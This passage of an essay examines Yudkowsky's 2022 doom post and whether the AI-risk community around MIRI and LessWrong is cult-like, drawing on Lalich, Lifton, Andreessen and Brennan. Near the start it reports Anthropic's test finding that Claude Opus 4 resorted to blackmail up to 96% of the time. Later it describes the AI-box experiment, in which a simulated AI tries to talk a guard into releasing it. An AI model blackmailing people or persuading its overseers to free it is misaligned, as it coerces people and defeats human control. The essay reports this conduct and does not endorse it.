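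His stronger argument is that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked about the danger openly enough to act together when a chance came. On this view, publishing a dark forecast can help keep it from coming true. Some readers took up alignment and MIRI later ran its own campaign, which both fit the argument, but MIRI began campaigning in earnest only after the public had become worried for other reasons.

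Turner's warning is the clearest example of one that led people to work against what it predicted. Tice and colleagues say his writing and that of several others heavily influenced their interest in the subject. Another group, which had an AI-story project under way, supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI for some of their experiments. Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in its test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The company credits a range of changes to its training and warns that its checks still can't rule out catastrophic behavior.

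Turner had predicted a specific problem and suggested experiments and remedies that a laboratory could try within months. Yudkowsky thought nobody had a remedy for the problem he described, so readers who wanted to prove him wrong first had to find one.

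## Is the message cult-like?

Yudkowsky's forecast that everyone will soon die, together with his devoted readership, reminds many people of a doomsday cult. Some sociologists avoid the word "cult" because using it condemns a group before anyone has studied it. People who use it about MIRI may mean that the forecast resembles a religious prophecy, that followers believe whatever Yudkowsky tells them, or that the group controls their lives. Evidence for one of these charges may not support the others. For example, a volcanologist who tells a town to flee may sound like a prophet without controlling anyone's life.

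### What scholars look for

The sociologist Janja Lalich once belonged to a radical political group, the Democratic Workers Party. In *Bounded Choice* (2004) she compared it with Heaven's Gate, a religious group whose last 39 members killed themselves in 1997, and found four features in both. A charismatic leader commands members' loyalty. A belief system explains everything and prescribes how members must change themselves to reach salvation. Explicit rules govern their behavior, and social pressure makes them want to conform. When all four work together, members still make choices, but they can hardly imagine leaving.

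The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton published an earlier list in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), after interviewing people who had gone through political re-education in Communist China. His eight criteria include controlling what people hear, treating a doctrine as beyond question, and trusting it over a person's own experience. Another is "loading the language", or reducing hard questions to short phrases that end discussion. In a later article, "Cult Formation", he added that cult leaders exploit their members, often for money or sex.

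The religion scholar Catherine Wessinger calls apocalyptic beliefs "catastrophic millennialism". Believers expect a disaster to destroy the present world soon and a saved community to follow it.

### The forecast as prophecy

Parts of the April post read like prophecy. Yudkowsky predicted the end of the world, wrote that nobody would listen to those who understood, and referred to "the last sane people". But unlike catastrophic millennialism, in which the faithful survive the disaster or gain from it, the post predicted that believers would die with everyone else. Many members of the wider community had hoped for a kind of heaven, in which aligned AI would end disease and perhaps death, but Yudkowsky was telling them they would probably never see it. A commenter joked that "There are no atheists in god-building doomsday cults" after one reader's father responded to the post by recommending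 prayer.

Prophets also have a reputation for explaining away their failures. One commenter, Jiro, asked whether Yudkowsky would admit his mistake if two years passed without serious danger from a hostile AI. Yudkowsky answered that he gave a probability of well over 50% to AI taking longer than that. Jiro then asked him to name a number of years and not extend it later. Jiro argued that Yudkowsky risked nothing by exaggerating, because everyone would know if he was right, but if he was wrong he could always say that people had not waited long enough.

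Someone else offered to concede in twenty years if they were both still "alive and free". Jiro replied that this person was not the one an audience treated as an authority. Another commenter agreed that people should change their minds if a long time passed, but saw no practical way for Yudkowsky to stake his reputation. Yudkowsky had explained in an earlier essay, which Bensinger quoted elsewhere in the comments, why he avoided naming years. He feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his unstated intuitions, and he thought such dates were bad for people's mental health.

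Jiro was right that years without a catastrophe should count against the forecast, but two such years are weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist expects a 7% chance of catastrophe each year and an optimist expects 0.5%. The pessimist gives two quiet years a probability of 86% and the optimist gives them 99%, so two quiet years favor the optimist by only about 1.14 to 1. Twenty would favor the optimist by nearly four to one. Yudkowsky can reasonably decline to name a date he doesn't know, but he also gave no probabilities for different dates, so his readers can't do this calculation for his forecast.

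### Yudkowsky's authority

Some readers looked up to Yudkowsky. One adopted his forecast on trust, and another called him "the anime protagonist". A third said they would be working on alignment if they had any ideas that could pass their "shoulder Eliezer test", in which they imagined him judging the ideas over their shoulder. According to one LessWrong user, people who entered the field in the year after the post often said they had thought MIRI was dealing with the problem.

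One admirer consoled Yudkowsky by saying that humanity survived in some other universe, very likely because of his "heroic attempts". Yudkowsky replied that he had been handed "an overly hard problem". The admirer answered that everyone had been handed it, and that Yudkowsky was the one who had decided to do something. But Yudkowsky did not claim that only he could solve the problem. He thought that he, Soares or Christiano could all do it if they could restart the world after each failure, and that possibly even Yann LeCun could, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and is one of the best-known skeptics of the danger.

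The private draft of Yudkowsky's arguments gave its readers a status that others lacked. After one of them praised it extravagantly, several people asked for copies, and two posted their email addresses. This resembled Scientology's practice of reserving its higher teachings for members who have advanced far enough, usually at great expense. The resemblance ended for most of the arguments nine weeks later, when Yudkowsky published his list for anyone to read and criticize.

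Yudkowsky also claimed knowledge that he had not published. During a long exchange about whether an AI that destroyed humanity might itself be happy, he wrote that people who disagreed with him would change their minds if they learned what he knew about consciousness. One commenter was tired of hearing him claim deep insight while giving outsiders "very little reason to believe" he had it. Two others replied that his argument in the comment under discussion did not depend on any secret. One of them, Bensinger, added that he would love to read Yudkowsky's model of consciousness.

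Commenters also discussed researchers who keep their ideas private because they think them dangerous. One suggested that these researchers could earn some trust by demonstrating what an idea can do, letting an independent expert examine it, or publishing other work that is impressive in the same way. Another, who called such researchers "sorcerers", thought donors could fund them without the public following their advice. Both proposals would let people value Yudkowsky's work without taking his unpublished conclusions on faith.

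The post's tone also invites the charge. Yudkowsky told the imaginary reader who wanted to lie for the greater good never to reason from expected utility again, saying "It is an art not meant for you." He described people who might overhear plain talk of doom as "less sane than ourselves". When the imaginary reader said that some of Yudkowsky's fans seemed dangerous, he answered that he had failed to teach them what he knew and should have warned them not to try. He was reminding everyone that he understood something they did not, even as he disowned his most reckless followers.

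Commenters did not treat Yudkowsky's word as final. The top comment, by AI_WAIFU, was a profane rejection of the post's framing. MIRI's own researchers had given very different estimates of the risk, and Bensinger told people that Yudkowsky, his colleague, could simply be wrong. Bensinger also asked readers to be "a bit less trigger-happy" about voting critical comments below zero, because people might start shaping their thoughts to win approval. For the same reason, another user began upvoting comments they disagreed with. Bensinger's request was needed because some comments had scores as low as −25 and −30, though a score alone doesn't show whether readers were punishing dissent or rudeness.

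A newcomer who recognized Yudkowsky's name from his older essays asked why everyone agreed that AI would kill humanity. Anna Salamon replied, "We're not," explaining that some people upvote a post because it helps the discussion. The newcomer still found the range of opinion narrow for such a bold prediction. Someone replying to another skeptic compared LessWrong to a Christian summer camp, where most people believe in God because believers are the ones who come. That skeptic had read Yudkowsky's essays without taking "every line as gospel", and thought people on the forum had forgotten their usual doubts.

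The summer-camp comparison explains much of the agreement without invoking obedience. Most people who had spent years on LessWrong had found Yudkowsky's earlier arguments persuasive, so they were likely to find the ones in this post persuasive too. But for the same reason, their agreement is poor evidence that he was right.

The post weakened his authority over some readers. One wrote years later that it had led them to something like "giving up faith in" MIRI. They no longer believed MIRI was working on a plan that would solve the problem, and decided they had to take responsibility themselves. The word "faith" supports the critics' account of how some people had regarded MIRI before April 2022, but a leader trying to keep followers dependent on him would hardly have told them that his organization had failed.

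### Control

Nobody, including MIRI's own researchers, had to accept the forecast or the framing. Readers could insult the post under a pseudonym and leave. A commenter defending LessWrong called it "the only cult that requires no contributions to be a part of" and said it had no formal hierarchy and no promise of salvation. MIRI asks for donations, but people can take part in the forum without giving anything.

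High-control groups try to make people afraid to leave, whereas Yudkowsky used Q6 of the post to let frightened readers walk away. But he did so condescendingly, since he left the serious work to those who agreed with him.

Lifton's criterion about language fits the post better. Yudkowsky recommended "die with dignity" partly as a shortcut that "yields the same answer much faster" than the full argument about consequences. When the imaginary reader kept proposing clever lies, he replied, "Stop. Just stop," and said this was why he had advised thinking in terms of dignity. Using a phrase to get people to stop reasoning is close to what Lifton described. But Yudkowsky also gave the longer argument, and readers scrutinized the phrase in hundreds of comments.

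Outsiders fear apocalyptic groups mainly because a few have turned violent, and Yudkowsky used the phrase partly to rule out desperate crimes.

Comments on a post can't show how much pressure people feel in private. For some members, especially around Berkeley, the community has provided friends, housing, partners and jobs. Someone in that position may find it hard to disagree even though no rule forbids it. Lalich distinguished this kind of influence from formal control. To measure it, a researcher would have to interview both people who stayed and people who left, and ask those who left what they lost by leaving.

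### The quarrel over public image

Yitz's brother, who had dismissed AI risk because he considered Yudkowsky an alarmist, also thought Yudkowsky gave off "culty" signals. Yitz gave two examples, Roko's basilisk and the AI-box experiment. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. A user posted it on LessWrong in 2010, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it, which made it famous. In the AI-box experiment, Yudkowsky played an AI that tries to talk a human guard into releasing it. He reported winning several times but would not publish the transcripts.

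Yitz could not blame his brother, since he would not study the arguments of an apparent doomsday cult either. He also knew of a person with enormous cultural influence who had lost interest after a Google researcher linked the rationalists to the far right. Yitz thought the link was false, but that such impressions mattered because even a few hostile people in powerful positions could do great damage.

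Another commenter replied that people who judge ideas by reputation were unlikely to contribute anything useful. Yitz pointed out that the commenter had probably never examined the doctrines of Scientology closely, and that nobody has time to investigate every strange group. He was right, because if people ignored reputation completely, any persistent crank could use up their time.

A commenter called TAG thought the obvious solution was to hire public relations professionals. TAG argued that every person the community needlessly put off made the world slightly more likely to end, yet members seemed to care more about "maintaining some sort of purity" than about saving the world. TAG suggested avoiding the most damaging subjects, such as race and IQ, which had alienated one well-known critic.

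Vaniver answered that some enemies were unavoidable, since people who want to build AI would dislike being told to stop. He also thought that careful messaging suited a group that already knew its plan, but this one still needed to think, and some of that thinking would look bad. Another user argued more bluntly that public relations requires a filter between what people believe and what they say, and that a community devoted to honesty should not have one. TAG replied that choosing what to say in public is not lying, and that members could speak freely in private.

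Defenders also disputed that Yudkowsky was bad at public relations. One argued that far fewer people would have heard of the problem without him, and that his admirers had funded his organization and others he inspired. Yitz granted that he was very good at persuading one sort of audience, but thought that a few blunders could alienate everyone else.

TAG's proposal could have made the community more cult-like in one respect. A group that speaks freely in private but keeps to approved messages in public has begun to control communication, which is one of the items on Lifton's list. In both of Yitz's examples, Yudkowsky aroused suspicion by withholding something. An experienced professional might still have helped by warning him that banning discussion of the basilisk would spread it.

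### Valentine and the press

Valentine's essay "Here's the Exit", published on LessWrong in late 2022, was about the gloomy mood of the whole forum, not just the April post. Valentine had helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with close ties to MIRI that taught reasoning skills, and wrote as an insider, from personal experience. Valentine argued that the thought of doom gave people with an older pain a reason to stay in a state of alarm that the body reserves for emergencies lasting minutes, even though AI gave them nothing to fight or flee.

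In the comments, Valentine compared this to alcoholism and saw "basically no point" in people working on AI risk until they had dealt with it, or could at least notice it and stop it from taking over. The advice is useful for anyone who recognizes the pattern, but the diagnosis is nearly impossible to refute. An alcoholic may deny having a problem, so if the comparison holds, a researcher's denial proves nothing. Lifton warned about groups that trust their theory over what people report about their own experience, and Valentine came close to doing that while offering people a way out. The diagnosis also doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because people can be frightened of a real danger.

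Ellen Huet's 2023 article for Bloomberg, "The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession", described harm in the wider rationalist and effective altruist communities, including sexual misconduct and mental breakdowns. A former member told her that people in the group felt chosen to see the truth and save the world. She also reported on a former MIRI researcher who spent weeks in hospital in 2017 with delusions that they had destroyed parts of the world. The researcher partly blamed a job that involved imagining extreme disasters.

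The researcher's breakdown came five years before the April post, so the post did not cause it. When she first told her story in 2021, other members of the community argued about how much MIRI had contributed. Huet had no evident financial interest in the dispute, though journalists look for striking cases. A few cases can't show whether breakdowns were more common there than among other young people in demanding jobs, but they do show that some people close to MIRI were under serious strain, which came more from daily life in the community than from any single essay.

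### Andreessen's charge

The investor Marc Andreessen used the word "cult" most directly. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), he wrote that the AI risk movement had the hallmarks of a "millenarian apocalypse cult". He complained that its members offered no testable hypothesis and could not say what would prove them wrong. He was attacking the movement as a whole. His firm invests heavily in AI companies that strict regulation could hurt.

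Andreessen's interests don't make him wrong, and Jiro, who had no known stake in AI, had made a similar complaint about the April post. But Andreessen moved too quickly from what people believe to how their group behaves. Climate scientists and opponents of nuclear weapons have also predicted catastrophe and demanded that society change. His demand for a test applies to his own forecast too, because nobody can yet run an experiment showing that a superhuman AI would be safe. Wessinger calls the hopeful counterpart of apocalyptic belief "progressive millennialism", in which humanity advances towards a saved world. Andreessen's essay, which promises that AI will save the world, fits that description at least as well as the April post fits the apocalyptic one.

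### Brennan on cults among rationalists

The most informative account is "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" (*Asterisk*, 2025) by Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community. Brennan looked at several small groups that had formed on the community's edges, including Leverage Research, whose staff experimented on their own psychology, and the Zizians, members of which have been charged in connection with several killings. These groups come much closer to Lalich's and Lifton's descriptions than LessWrong does, because in each, a few people lived or worked closely together and lost touch with anyone who might have corrected them.

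Brennan traced part of the problem to Yudkowsky's early essays. The essays seem to promise that people can learn a better way of thinking and use it to help decide humanity's future. Newcomers hoping for this mostly find other people who like to talk, and some newcomers then follow anyone who claims to have the real method. As a member of the community, Brennan had better access to former members of these groups than most journalists, but also some reason to distinguish those groups from the rest of the community.

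Brennan was not writing about the April post, but the post is relevant to that promise. Yudkowsky told readers that even he and his colleagues had failed, so anyone who believed him had less reason to trust a new teacher with a secret method. But he also told them that everyone was about to die, and people who believe that may accept demands they would otherwise refuse. His warnings against comfortable assumptions and desperate schemes would protect readers who took them seriously, but not those who accepted only the forecast.

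### The 2025 book and a demand for an accounting

The comparison with religion returned when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The *New York Times* called Yudkowsky a "prophet of doom" in the headline of a profile by Kevin Roose, and Stephen Marche, reviewing the book for the same newspaper, likened it to a Scientology manual. His objection was mainly to the book's style, specifically its parables and supplementary material. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, shared some of Yudkowsky and Soares's worries but criticized their reasoning in her magazine. Her review is better evidence about the community than Marche's comparison, because in it someone close to the community publicly rejects its leaders' arguments.

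A LessWrong discussion in the same year raised a more specific complaint about MIRI's leaders. One critic thought MIRI should have followed the April post with a searching public review of what had gone wrong, but had simply changed direction instead. The critic argued that Yudkowsky had helped to create a movement for AI safety whose main results were OpenAI, which the critic considered a catastrophe, and a profession consisting largely of dishonest people. Somebody suggested that Yudkowsky had written the post to provoke such a review. Another user found that implausible, given that Yudkowsky was MIRI's main decision-maker and had long favored secrecy, even among its own staff.

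Others thought MIRI had changed. One said that before 2022 it had been much more willing to go along with AI companies and effective altruists, and that it now criticized them openly. The head of LessWrong said he had spent hundreds of hours, perhaps more than a thousand, on reviews of this kind or on calling for them, and had distanced himself from much of the community as a result. The critic still wanted MIRI to explain why the old approach had seemed reasonable and what it had learned from the failure. Members of a cult can rarely demand this in public, but the critic was right that MIRI could allow the demand without answering it.
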